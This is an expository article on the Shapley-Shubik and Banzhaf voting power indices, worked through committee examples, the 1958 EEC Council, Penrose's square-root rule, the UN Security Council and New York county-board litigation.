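# The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf power indices, from weighted voting to feature importance

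## Weighted voting and the question of who can change a result

In weighted voting, members of a group cast different numbers of votes. Shareholders usually vote this way, with one vote for each ordinary share, and a parliament comes close to it when every party votes as a disciplined block, as Kaniovski and Kurz (2015) point out in *Representation-Compatible Power Indices*. A member with twice as many votes often does not have twice the influence. A power index therefore measures influence by how often a member's vote can change the result, averaged over the ways the other members might line up.

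The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published one of the two main power indices in 1954. The other is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who wrote about it in 1965, though Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, had set out the essential idea in 1946. Researchers have since applied both indices to machine-learning models, treating input features as voters.

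The original worry, set out by Shapley and Shubik (1954) in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, was that people who redesign a legislature can seldom predict the effect more than roughly, and that the mathematics of a voting rule can hide a bias its designers neither suspected nor intended. Finding such a bias requires looking beyond how many votes each member has to which combinations of members can win.

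### A committee of three

A committee has members A, B and C, who hold 3, 2 and 1 votes. A motion passes if it gets at least 4 of the 6 votes. This is usually written [4; 3, 2, 1], with the quota first and the weights after it.

Game theorists call the members players and any set of players a coalition. In a vote, the coalition is everyone who votes yes, whether or not they agreed to vote together. The empty set and the full committee both count as coalitions, so there are eight coalitions for three players and 2ⁿ for n players. The model allows only yes and no votes. This limitation matters little for a rule like this one, because an abstention adds nothing to the 4 votes required and so works as a no. The model does not fit rules that treat abstentions differently.

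A value function v gives every coalition a number, such as the amount of money its members earn together. If A earns 4 alone, B earns 3 alone and the two earn 10 together, then v(A) = 4, v(B) = 3 and v(AB) = 10. In voting, v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. A game with only these two values is a simple game if the empty coalition loses, the full coalition wins, and adding players never turns a win into a loss. A weighted voting game is a simple game in which a coalition wins exactly when its members' weights add up to at least the quota.

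In [4; 3, 2, 1] the eight coalitions come out as follows.

| Coalition | Votes | Result | Critical players |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | loses | – |
| A | 3 | loses | – |
| B | 2 | loses | – |
| C | 1 | loses | – |
| BC | 3 | loses | – |
| AB | 5 | wins | A, B |
| AC | 4 | wins | A, C |
| ABC | 6 | wins | A |

The last column depends on a player's marginal contribution to a coalition, which is the change in value when the player joins, v(S with i) minus v(S). When B joins A, the value goes from 0 to 1, so B's marginal contribution is 1. When B joins A and C, who already win with 4 votes, it is 0. A losing coalition is a swing for a player if it wins once that player joins, and the player is then critical in the enlarged coalition. A has three swings (B, C, and B with C). B and C each have one, the coalition of A alone.

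So B has twice as many votes as C but the same opportunities to change the result. Each can turn A's 3 votes into a majority, and neither can change the result without A. A belongs to every winning coalition and therefore has a veto, but it is not a dictator, because its 3 votes alone cannot pass a motion.

If the quota rises by one, to [5; 3, 2, 1], C loses all its power. A and B win together with 5 votes, A and C fall short with 4, and C never changes the result by joining a coalition. C is now a null player, meaning that its marginal contribution to every coalition is zero. Many writers call such a player a "dummy", but Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, distinguishes the two terms. In Mayer's usage, a dummy adds to any coalition exactly what it is worth alone, so a dummy in a simple game is either a null player or a dictator. Mayer traces the idea of the null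 player to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who noticed that a player might belong to no minimal winning coalition. A winning coalition is minimal if it would lose whenever any one member left.

The second way of looking at the committee is to suppose that the players join the yes side one after another. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) describes the familiar picture, in which shareholders, delegates or parties cast their weights in turn and one of them is the first to bring the total to the required majority. That player is the pivot. Three players can join in six orders.

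| Order of joining | Running total | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, **5**, 6 | B |
| A, C, B | 3, **4**, 6 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, **5**, 6 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 3, **6** | A |
| C, A, B | 1, **4**, 6 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, **6** | A |

A is the pivot four times, B once and C once. B and C are level again.

The vocabulary can confuse anyone who reads further. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025), for instance, uses "pivotal" for a player without whom a coalition would lose, even though no order is involved. Keeping "critical" for sets and "pivot" for orders avoids this confusion.

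The players in these definitions need not be people. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, mention uses in neuroscience, threshold logic and reliability engineering, where the weights can represent the importance of components and the quota can represent the point at which the system fails.

### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

The textbook case of votes without power is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Article 148 of its founding treaty, in the English text that WIPO publishes, gave four votes each to Germany, France and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A decision on a Commission proposal needed twelve of the seventeen votes. This game is written [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

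Luxembourg was a null player, even though it had far more votes per person than West Germany. *Voting power*, a post on the mathematics blog Numbers and Shapes, points out that West Germany had about 160 times as many people but only four times as many votes. Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other countries voting yes held exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because all their weights were even.

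The full list of winning coalitions confirms it. There are fourteen, in seven pairs that differ only in whether Luxembourg belongs.

| Members other than Luxembourg | Number of such sets | Votes without / with Luxembourg | Critical players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 1 | 12 / 13 | all three |
| Two of the large three, with Belgium and the Netherlands | 3 | 12 / 13 | all four |
| The large three, with Belgium or the Netherlands | 2 | 14 / 15 | the large three |
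| All five | 1 | 16 / 17 | none |

Counting both halves of each pair, Germany, France and Italy are each critical in ten coalitions, and Belgium and the Netherlands are each critical in six. Each large country had twice as many votes as a middle-sized one but was critical in only five-thirds as many coalitions.

Luxembourg's vote was null under only one voting rule, which many accounts fail to mention. Under a second clause of Article 148, when the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, the twelve votes had to come from at least four members. Germany, France and Italy had twelve votes together but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth. Mayer shows that this double condition is equivalent to a single weighted game, [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1], in which Luxembourg has exactly one swing. Some decisions also required unanimity, which gave every member a veto.

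Mayer goes further and concludes that Luxembourg was not a null player in the early Community. Mayer argues partly from the close ties among Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. If those three decide their position by majority and cast their five votes together, Luxembourg can matter even under the plain twelve-vote rule. Suppose Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg are in favour. Belgium and Luxembourg are a majority of the Benelux bloc, so all five of its votes go in favour and the motion passes with 13. If Luxembourg changes its mind, the bloc votes against and the motion fails with 8. This is a good argument about how the Council may have worked, but a bloc that binds its members is a different game from [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], in which Luxembourg is still a null player.

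Luxembourg gained voting power at the first enlargement, even though its share of the votes fell from about 5.9 to 3.4 per cent. According to a table of Council weights by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, Luxembourg held 2 of the 58 votes from 1973, and a majority required 41. The four largest members together had 40, so Luxembourg's votes could change a result for the first time under the plain weighted rule.

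Weights do not always mislead this badly. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) discusses Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, who feared that the large states would have more than their fair share of power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted together. Martin was right that power can be out of proportion to votes. But Felsenthal and Machover find that in that House, with thirteen blocs of between 1 and 10 votes, power on Penrose's and Banzhaf's measure would have been almost exactly proportional to votes. One has to work through the coalitions to find out whether the weights are a fair guide in a given case.

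### Different weights, same game

An example in Wolfram's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, an interactive demonstration, has three players with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a quota of 51. The first player wins with either of the others, but the other two together have only 50 votes and lose. The winning coalitions match those of [4; 3, 2, 1], so the two are the same game with different labels on the players. The player with 49 votes has no more power than the player with 1. The same game can also be written [3; 2, 1, 1], which makes the equality of B and C obvious by giving them the same weight.

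Every weighted voting game can be represented by infinitely many sets of weights, as *Solving Weighted Voting Game Design Problems Optimally* (2012) notes. For example, multiplying the quota and all the weights by ten produces another set. The list of minimal winning coalitions stays the same. Kaniovski and Kurz illustrate this with [51; 47, 46, 5, 2], where any two of the first three players win and the fourth is null. Without the null player, the game is equivalent to [2; 1, 1, 1], ordinary majority rule among three equal players, even though the first has 47 votes and the third has 5.

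With three players, the many possible weightings produce at most five kinds of game, according to Macmillan's *Voting Systems*, a textbook chapter, if any two winning coalitions must share a member so that a motion and its opposite cannot both pass. The five are: one player dictates; two players must agree and the third is null; one player needs either of the others; any two players win; or all three must agree. With weights 3, 2 and 1, a quota of 5 gives the second game, a quota of 4 the third, and a quota of 6 the fifth.

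Some simple games cannot be represented by weights and a quota. In an example from Université Paris-Dauphine lecture notes, four players have the minimal winning coalitions {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If weights existed, each of these pairs would reach the quota, so the four weights would total at least twice the quota. But {1, 3} and {2, 4} both lose, so each would fall below the quota and the same four weights would total less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction.

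The EU Council currently requires the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, and a minority needs at least four states to block. No single list of weights reproduces this rule. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) treats it as a combination of three weighted voting games and reports that the blocking clause has almost no effect on the power indices.

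A measure of power must therefore depend only on which coalitions win. A measure based directly on the weights would give different answers for [4; 3, 2, 1] and [51; 50, 49, 1], although the same coalitions win in both. It also couldn't be applied to a game without weights.

### Sets of supporters or orders of joining

That requirement still leaves open how to think about coalitions. Lecture slides from the University of Kansas describe two options, in which players join a coalition all at once or one at a time. Banzhaf's index uses the first and counts the sets in which a player is critical, while Shapley and Shubik's uses the second and counts the orders in which a player is the pivot.

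The counts differ because a winning coalition can have several critical players, or none, while an order always has exactly one pivot. The slides use the game [17; 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1], with the players joining in the order 4, 6, 1, 5, 2, 3, 7. The running total goes 3, 4, 10, 12, 16, 19, so player 3 is the pivot because it takes the total past the quota of 17. The six players who have joined by then hold 19 votes, and their coalition would lose if any member with 3 or more votes left. Players 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore all critical, but the order gives all the credit to player 3 because it happened to join last of the six.

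In [4; 3, 2, 1] the effect is small. A is critical in three sets and pivotal in four orders, while B is critical in one set and pivotal in one order. A has the extra order because its swing with B and C is a single set, but B and C can arrive in two orders before A completes the majority.

Banzhaf objected in 1965 to treating the order in which legislators appear as important, and the objection is somewhat persuasive, since members of most committees vote at the same time. Felsenthal and Machover consider it a misunderstanding and deny that the Shapley-Shubik index depends on assuming that players join in random order. In their view, the real disagreement is over what power means. Banzhaf meant a member's influence on whether a motion passes, while Shapley and Shubik's approach treats power as the share a member can expect when the winners divide a fixed prize.

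## Two measures of voting power, 1946–1954

The earliest attempt to calculate voting power that Felsenthal and Machover know of is from January 1788, when Luther Martin argued in *Genuine Information V* that Virginia, with ten delegates in the new House of Representatives, would have more than ten times as much power as Delaware, with one. Martin counted the ways five states could outvote the other eight, and found that Virginia could do it with 64 different sets of four partners and Delaware with only two, which gave Virginia 32 times the chance. The correct figure for Virginia is 69, but a more serious problem is that he counted only coalitions of five states. Five states out of thirteen have a majority of the delegates only if several of them are large, so the count favours large states.

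### Penrose's coin-flipping voters

Penrose was thinking about the United Nations when he took up the problem of measuring voting power in 1946. Like many people at the time, he looked forward to the UN becoming a kind of federal world government, according to Machover (2007) in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*. Such a government would need a fair way to divide votes among countries of very different sizes, which required measuring what the votes were worth.

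Penrose began from the idea that powerful voters get their way more often. Let r be the probability that the result goes the way a given voter votes. This probability depends on luck as well as influence, because even a null player who votes at random is on the winning side half the time. Penrose therefore defined power as the amount by which r exceeds one half.

Calculating r requires an assumption about how people vote. Penrose wrote of "random voting" by "indifferent" voters, which Felsenthal and Machover take to mean that each voter independently votes yes or no with probability 1/2 each. All 2ⁿ ways n voters can divide are then equally likely. The definition works for any simple game, but Penrose considered only simple majority decisions, including ones with blocs that cast several votes together.

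He also observed that the excess over one half is exactly half the probability that the voter is critical. If ψ (the Greek letter psi) stands for that probability, then

r = 1/2 + ψ/2.

Penrose gave no proof, but there is a short one. The 2ⁿ divisions form pairs that differ only in player i's vote. In a share ψ of the pairs, the result changes with i's vote, so i is on the winning side in both divisions. In the rest, the result is the same whichever way i votes, so i is on the winning side in only one. Hence r = ψ × 1 + (1 − ψ) × 1/2 = 1/2 + ψ/2.

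Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use the EEC Council of 1958 as an example. Its six countries can divide in 64 ways, which form 32 pairs that differ only in Belgium's vote. Belgium's vote changes the result in 6 pairs but not in the other 26. Belgium is therefore on the winning side in 2 × 6 + 26 = 38 of the 64 divisions, and its ψ is 6/32, or 3/16. Germany, France and Italy are each on the winning side in 42 divisions and each have a ψ of 5/16. Luxembourg is on the winning side in 32 divisions, so its ψ is zero.

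In a short book of 1952 Penrose doubled the definition without explaining why, so that power became 2r − 1, which is ψ itself. It runs from 0 for a null player to 1 for a dictator. This is the quantity that most writers now call the Banzhaf measure. In the notation of value functions,

ψᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S of the other players. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these, so the formula is a plain average of player i's marginal contributions. In the committee [4; 3, 2, 1], A has swings in three of the four coalitions of B and C, and B and C each have a swing in one of four. The Banzhaf measure is therefore 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Counting successes gives the same answer, since A is on the winning side in seven of the eight divisions and B and C in five each.

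A thought experiment that Felsenthal and Machover trace to Morris expresses ψ in money. Someone will gain £1 million if the committee passes a motion and lose £1 million if it does not, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. Three of the eight coalitions win, so this person's expected loss is £250,000. If they buy A's vote and cast it in favour, the chance of passing rises from 3/8 to 3/4, and they expect to gain £500,000. A's vote is therefore worth up to £750,000 to them, or ψ times £1 million. B's vote would raise the chance only to 1/2, so it is worth £250,000.

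All of this requires the coin tosses to be independent. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines power as the chance that a motion passes if the voter says yes, minus the chance that it passes if the voter says no. For B in the committee, that is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the same as ψ. But if Luxembourg had always waited in 1958 to see which side was winning and then joined it, every motion it supported would have passed and every motion it opposed would have failed. Its r and its power on this definition would both have been 1, even though its vote never changed a result.

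### The square-root rule

In 1946, Penrose mainly studied an assembly to which each country elects one representative. A citizen's vote affects the assembly's decision only if it decides the national election and the country's vote decides the result in the assembly. If all the voters act independently, the citizen's power is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

Take a country with an odd number of voters, n. One citizen decides the election when the other n − 1 voters split evenly. Write n − 1 as 2j. The others can vote in 2²ʲ equally likely ways, and (2j)!/(j!)² of these are even splits, so the chance of an even split is

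(2j)! / (j!)² ÷ 2²ʲ.

For large k, Stirling's formula gives k! ≈ √(2πk) × (k/e)ᵏ. When we substitute it for both factorials, nearly everything cancels, leaving 1/√(πj). Since j is about n/2, a citizen's chance of deciding the election is roughly √(2/(πn)).

| Voters in the country | Chance that the others split evenly | Council power needed, smallest country = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.0796 | 1 |
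| 10,001 | 0.00798 | about 10 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.000798 | about 100 |

If one country has a hundred times as many voters as another, each of its voters has about a tenth of the chance of deciding the country's election. Voters in the two countries have equal influence in the assembly if the larger country's representative has ten times as much power there. Penrose concluded that a country's power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters.

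The rule is a compromise between equal power for countries and power in proportion to population. West Germany had about 160 times as many people as Luxembourg in 1958, so under the rule it should have had between twelve and thirteen times as much power. If it had had 160 times as much, each West German would have had more than twelve times as much influence as each Luxembourger, because a citizen's chance of deciding the election falls more slowly than the population rises.

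Penrose also calculated cases in which small groups that vote together do surprisingly well in this model. Among a million coin-flipping voters, the gap between the yes and no votes has a standard deviation of 1,000. A "resolute" bloc of 1,000 further voters, only a thousandth of the electorate, can therefore change the result about 68 per cent of the time and gets its way in about 84 per cent of votes.

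The square-root rule requires countries to choose their representatives by simple majority and each representative to vote as the majority at home wants. Felsenthal and Machover note that Penrose assumed this without saying so. The rule is most sensitive to a third condition, that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. If every voter had a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, the probability of an even split among a million voters would shrink by a factor of about e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits.

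Whether real elections come close to this is an empirical question, but Penrose defended the assumption on other grounds. In 1952 he conceded that indifference does not match the facts as people usually understand them, but argued that voting is much more random than it seems to the voter, because nobody can easily predict what an elected representative will have to decide. This is a reasonable argument for not favouring yes or no in advance, but a weaker one for the exact square root, because not knowing which way a country will lean is no reason to assume that it will not lean at all.

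The rule also concerns power and not votes, a difference that mattered when European governments finally discussed it. Before the Nice conference of 2000, Sweden proposed giving each EU member votes roughly in proportion to the square root of its population, with a quota of 71.57 per cent. Machover finds that quota too high for power to stay close to votes. A later scheme, the Jagiellonian Compromise, uses square-root weights but also has a formula for the quota. With the weights wᵢ scaled to add up to 1, the quota is

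q = 1/2 × (1 + √(Σ wᵢ²)),

which came to 61.57 per cent for the 27 members in 2007. Machover considers the scheme ideal in principle, but argues that its supporters should not insist on the exact quota, since anything from about 55 to 69 per cent would serve nearly as well. Poland pressed for it at the summit of June 2007 and found little support.

### When power follows weight

Penrose's book of 1952 also contained an approximation for large bodies whose members have different weights. If the quota is half the total weight, and each member's weight is small compared with the total, then member a's power is roughly

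ψₐ ≈ wₐ × √(2/(π × Σw²)),

where Σw² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. If every weight is 1, this becomes √(2/(πn)), the chance of an even split again. The square root is the same for every member, so when one member's power is divided by another's it cancels, leaving the ratio of their weights. In a large enough body, a member with twice the votes should have about twice the power.

The case of Luxembourg partly contradicts this. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, show that Penrose's conditions are not sufficient. Suppose one member has 1 vote, all the others have 2, and a motion needs more than half the total. If the number of other members is odd, the small member is null, because the others' votes for a motion can never be exactly one short of the number needed. If it is even, the small member has exactly as much power as each of the others. As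 members join one by one, the ratio of the small member's power to another member's therefore alternates between 0 and 1 and never settles at 1/2, the ratio of their votes. Luxembourg had the same problem in 1958, when it was the only member with an odd number of votes.

Lindner and Machover regard such cases as contrived and prove that power follows weight under stricter conditions. For the Banzhaf measure with a quota of one half, the result holds if the weights are whole numbers from a finite list and the weights that keep recurring have no common divisor greater than 1. The counterexample fails this condition because only the weight 2 keeps recurring. They also prove a version for the Shapley-Shubik index that holds for any quota, provided that each member's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero while the combined share of all members with that same weight does not.

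Real assemblies can come close to the limit with fairly few members. Lindner and Machover find that, under the Treaty of Nice's rules for an EU of 27 states, each state's share of total Banzhaf power is within 10 per cent of its share of the votes, and the difference is under 5 per cent for the Shapley-Shubik index. Weights are a poor guide to power mainly in small bodies and in bodies where a few members have much more weight than the rest.

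Hardly anyone in the field read Penrose at the time. The Cold War ended hopes for a world government, and mainstream researchers ignored his theory along with his proposal. Felsenthal and Machover find his name almost absent from the main literature on voting power until the late 1990s. By then most researchers had learned to think about the subject from Shapley and Shubik.

### Shapley's value and the pivot

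Shapley came to the problem from cooperative game theory, which studies how players can gain by working together. In 1953 he published a way to express each player's prospects in such a game as a single number. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this number as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Penrose's measure would fit the same description, but the two measures differ in what "at random" means.

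Shapley's value assumes that the players join one at a time in random order. Each player receives its marginal contribution, which is the amount it adds to what the earlier players earn, and its value is the average of these contributions over all orders. In the earlier example, A and B earn 4 and 3 alone and 10 together. If A joins first, A receives 4 and B receives 6. If B joins first, B receives 3 and A receives 7. The averages are 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. They add up to 10 because the contributions in every order add up to what the full coalition earns. Game theorists call this property efficiency.

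Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, since eleven players can join in nearly 40 million. But player i's contribution depends only on which players came earlier and not on how they were arranged. For a given coalition S with |S| members, i joins immediately after S in every order that has three parts: the members of S in any arrangement, then i, then everyone else in any arrangement. There are |S|! arrangements of the first part and (n − |S| − 1)! of the last, out of n! orders in all. Adding up over coalitions gives

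φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum again runs over all coalitions S of the other players, and φ is the Greek letter phi.

In 1954 Shapley and Shubik applied this formula to simple games. A marginal contribution in a simple game is 1 for the pivot and 0 for everyone else, so φᵢ is the share of orders in which i is the pivot. Every order has one pivot, so the players' shares add up to 1. Shapley and Shubik claimed in a footnote to *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* that any other way of dividing power would violate either symmetry between members in equal positions or additivity across independent committees, but the proof they cited does not establish this for voting games.

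Sometimes one can find the index without the formula. Suppose a motion needs the approval of a mayor and at least M members of a council of N. The mayor is the pivot if M or more councillors have already joined. In a random order, the mayor is equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 positions and is the pivot in the last N − M + 1 of them. The ratio of the mayor's power to the council's is therefore N − M + 1 to M, as given in another footnote in the paper. If a council with an odd number of members decides by simple majority, the mayor has as much power as the whole council. The committee [4; 3, 2, 1] works in the same way, with A as the mayor and B and C as a council in which one vote is enough. The ratio is 2 to 1, so A has 2/3 of the power, and B and C have 1/6 each.

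The paper also discusses company shareholders. If a company has two equally large shareholders, the small ones have more power per share than the large ones. The simplest case is [3; 2, 2, 1], where any two of the three shareholders can win a vote together, so the smallest has a third of the power with only a fifth of the shares.

### The Security Council

One of Shapley and Shubik's examples was the UN Security Council, which then had eleven members. A resolution needed seven votes, and each of the five permanent members could veto it. If an abstention counts as a no, this is the weighted voting game [27; 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The five permanent members and any two others have a total weight of 27, which is just enough to pass a resolution. If one permanent member votes no, the other ten members have a total weight of only 26.

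A non-permanent member is the pivot only if it joins seventh, after all five permanent members and exactly one other non-permanent member. There are five choices for that other member. The six members who have joined already can be in any of 6! arrangements, and the four still to come can be in any of 4!. The index is therefore

5 × 6! × 4! / 11! = 1/462,

or about 0.22 per cent. The six non-permanent members together have 6/462, about 1.3 per cent. The permanent members share the other 98.7 per cent equally, which gives each of them 19.74 per cent. On this index, one permanent member has 91.2 times as much power as one non-permanent member.

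The 1965 reform added four non-permanent members and raised the requirement to nine votes. *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, an article on the mathematics website Gonit Sora, reports that the permanent members' combined share fell only to 98.14 per cent. Ten non-permanent members now shared the rest, so each had less than before, and the ratio of a permanent member's share to a non-permanent member's rose to about 105.

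These figures describe an idealised council. Felsenthal and Machover object that Shapley misrepresented the real council's voting rule, because a permanent member's abstention, unlike a no vote, does not block a resolution.

### How much each coalition size counts

Both measures average the same marginal contributions, but they weight coalitions differently. *Voting Power and Proportional Representation of Voters* describes the difference using probabilities that match the two formulas exactly. Under the Banzhaf measure, all coalitions are equally likely. Under the Shapley value, all coalition sizes are equally likely, and so are all coalitions of a given size.

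In a game with three players, a player can join a coalition of 0, 1 or 2 others.

| Size of coalition joined | Number of coalitions | Shapley-Shubik weight of each | Banzhaf weight of each | A's swings | B's swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

A's Shapley-Shubik index is 2 × 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, and its Banzhaf measure is 3/4. B and C each have one swing, worth 1/6 on the Shapley-Shubik index and 1/4 on the Banzhaf measure. A has four times as much power as B on the Shapley-Shubik index and three times as much on the Banzhaf measure. The ratios differ because A's swing with both B and C has twice the weight of a swing with only one of them in the Shapley-Shubik index, but the same weight in the Banzhaf measure.

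The gap can be far wider in a larger body. In the eleven-member Security Council, a permanent member has 57 swings among the 1,024 coalitions of the other ten.

| Size of coalition joined | Permanent member's swings | Contribution to Shapley-Shubik index | Contribution to Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.65% | 1.46% |
| 7 | 20 | 1.52% | 1.95% |
| 8 | 15 | 3.03% | 1.46% |
| 9 | 6 | 5.45% | 0.59% |
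| 10 | 1 | 9.09% | 0.10% |
| All sizes | 57 | 19.74% | 5.57% |

Nearly half of a permanent member's Shapley-Shubik index comes from a single coalition, in which all ten other members have already voted yes. A non-permanent member has only five swings, all with coalitions of six, which have small weights in the Shapley-Shubik index. Its Banzhaf measure is 5/1,024, or 0.49 per cent. A permanent member is 11.4 times as powerful as a non-permanent one on the Banzhaf measure, against 91.2 times on the Shapley-Shubik index. Using the larger figure to measure the veto's value assumes that near-unanimous support is as common as an even split.

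The totals differ as well. In the committee of three, the Banzhaf measures add up to 5/4 because two players can be critical at once, as A and B are when only they vote yes. For the same reason, adding the measures of several players does not give their power as a group. In 1958, France, Germany and Belgium had measures of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 0.8125. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that if the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc of ten votes would have had a measure of 0.75.

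A fixed total also hides changes that affect everyone equally. With three equal players, the Shapley-Shubik index is 1/3 for each whether a motion needs two votes or all three. The Banzhaf measure is 1/2 for each when two votes are needed, since a player is critical whenever the other two disagree. It falls to 1/4 when all three are needed, because a player is then critical only when both of the others vote yes.

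## Banzhaf, the New York courts and Coleman, 1965–1971

American courts gave the measurement of voting power a practical use in the 1960s. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court allowed federal courts to hear complaints about unequal electoral districts. In 1964 it required districts of roughly equal population, for Congress in *Wesberry v. Sanders* and for state legislatures in *Reynolds v. Sims*. This principle, "one person, one vote", posed a problem for New York county boards that gave every town one seat regardless of population. Weighted voting seemed like an easy solution, since every town could keep its seat while its supervisor cast votes in proportion to the town's population.

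Banzhaf, who had an engineering degree and had just finished law school, argued in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) that this was an illusion. He held that a legislator has power only if his vote can affect whether a measure passes, and that his power is proportional to the number of voting combinations in which he could change the result.

Felsenthal and Machover trace how this definition changed over three articles. In 1965 Banzhaf declined to assume anything about how likely each combination of votes was, so he had no reason to count them all equally. A year later he argued that they deserve equal weight because they are all equally possible in advance. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) measured power by the fraction of all combinations in which a voter can change the result. Penrose had defined this measure, ψ, sixteen years earlier, but Banzhaf did not know of his work.

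### Nassau County's board

In 1964, the six supervisors on the board of Nassau County, on Long Island, cast 115 votes between them, and a motion needed 58 to pass. The game is [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2].

| Supervisor | Votes | Swings (of 32 coalitions) | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, first | 31 | 16 | 1/2 |
| Hempstead, second | 31 | 16 | 1/2 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 1/2 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 0 |
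| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes and could pass a motion. The three smallest had only 25 votes together, so with one large member they had at most 56, which was not enough. The result therefore depended entirely on the three large members. The other three supervisors were null players, meaning that their votes could never change the result. One of them was North Hempstead's supervisor, who cast 18 per cent of the votes, only seven fewer than Oyster Bay's.

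The measure treats the two Hempstead supervisors as independent. If they always voted together, their 62 votes would pass any motion, and Oyster Bay would become a null player too.

### What the courts made of it

New York's highest court took up Banzhaf's argument in 1967, in a case about Washington and Saratoga counties. Each town or city had one supervisor, even though the towns of Washington County ranged from 426 people to 11,012. Both boards had proposed weighted voting as a remedy. Washington's plan gave a town one vote for every 279 residents. No supervisor could cast more than 15 votes, so Kingsbury, the largest town, would have three supervisors with 13 votes each. The smallest towns would each have one supervisor with two votes.

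In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, Fuld (1967), writing for the court, accepted Banzhaf's standard and required each legislator's chance of casting a decisive vote to correspond roughly to the population represented. He gave two examples of plans that would fail. In one, a legislator who represents 60 per cent of the population casts 60 per cent of the votes, and so has all the power under majority rule. In the other, a legislator who represents 5 per cent of the population can never cast a decisive vote, just as Luxembourg could not in 1958 and three of Nassau's supervisors could not. Some members would also have more sway over their colleagues through expertise, wealth or reputation, but Fuld did not consider this a constitutional problem.

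Nobody could tell by looking whether the two plans met this standard. Fuld held that experience would not help, because only each legislator's theoretical power mattered. A board that wanted weighted voting therefore had to produce a computer analysis showing that its plan was fair. Neither board had done so, and the court gave them 60 days to submit valid plans. One judge, Breitel, dissented, arguing that challengers should have to prove a plan unfair. He also thought the alternatives were worse, since equal districts would either make the boards too large to deliberate or merge small towns with bigger neighbours.

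If people vote as independently as the square-root argument assumes, the court's standard, which makes legislators' power proportional to population, favours voters in large towns. Suppose one town has four times as many people as another, and each elects one supervisor. Fuld's standard gives the larger town's supervisor four times the power. Each voter in the larger town is half as likely as one in the smaller town to decide the local election, and so has twice as much influence over the board.

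Nassau County tried to comply, and a computer analyst went through more than 2,000 voting combinations before the board settled on the plan that the state's highest court upheld in *Franklin v. Krause* in 1973. By 1982 the board's voting game was [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6].

| Municipality | Share of population | Votes | Swings | Share of all swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 15 + 13 | 53.8% |
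| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 11 | 21.2% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 9 | 17.3% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 3 | 5.8% |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 1 | 1.9% |

This was much closer to the population figures than the 1964 board had been, but Long Beach, with only one more vote than Glen Cove, had three times as many swings. On decisions that needed 72 votes, Oyster Bay and North Hempstead had nine swings each, even though Oyster Bay had 22 votes and North Hempstead 15. An ordinary majority of 55 votes was unworkable because Hempstead's supervisors had 58 between them and would have controlled every decision.

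Residents who sued the county in 1991 said that the two Hempstead supervisors voted together most of the time, if not always. When they did, Glen Cove was still a null player. Hempstead's 58 votes and Glen Cove's 6 made 64, one short of the quota of 65, while Hempstead and any other town could reach the quota without Glen Cove. The computer analysis could not show this because it was based on the assumption that all six supervisors voted independently.

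In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, Spatt (1993), a federal district judge, ruled for the residents, relying mainly on a 1989 Supreme Court decision about New York City's Board of Estimate. The Court had declined to use Banzhaf's method in that case because it was theoretical and took no account of how the board worked from day to day. The method had also been criticized in a 1971 decision for ignoring party, race and past voting. Spatt held that weighted voting as Nassau practised it violated the principle of one person, one vote, and added that hardly any citizen could understand the system.

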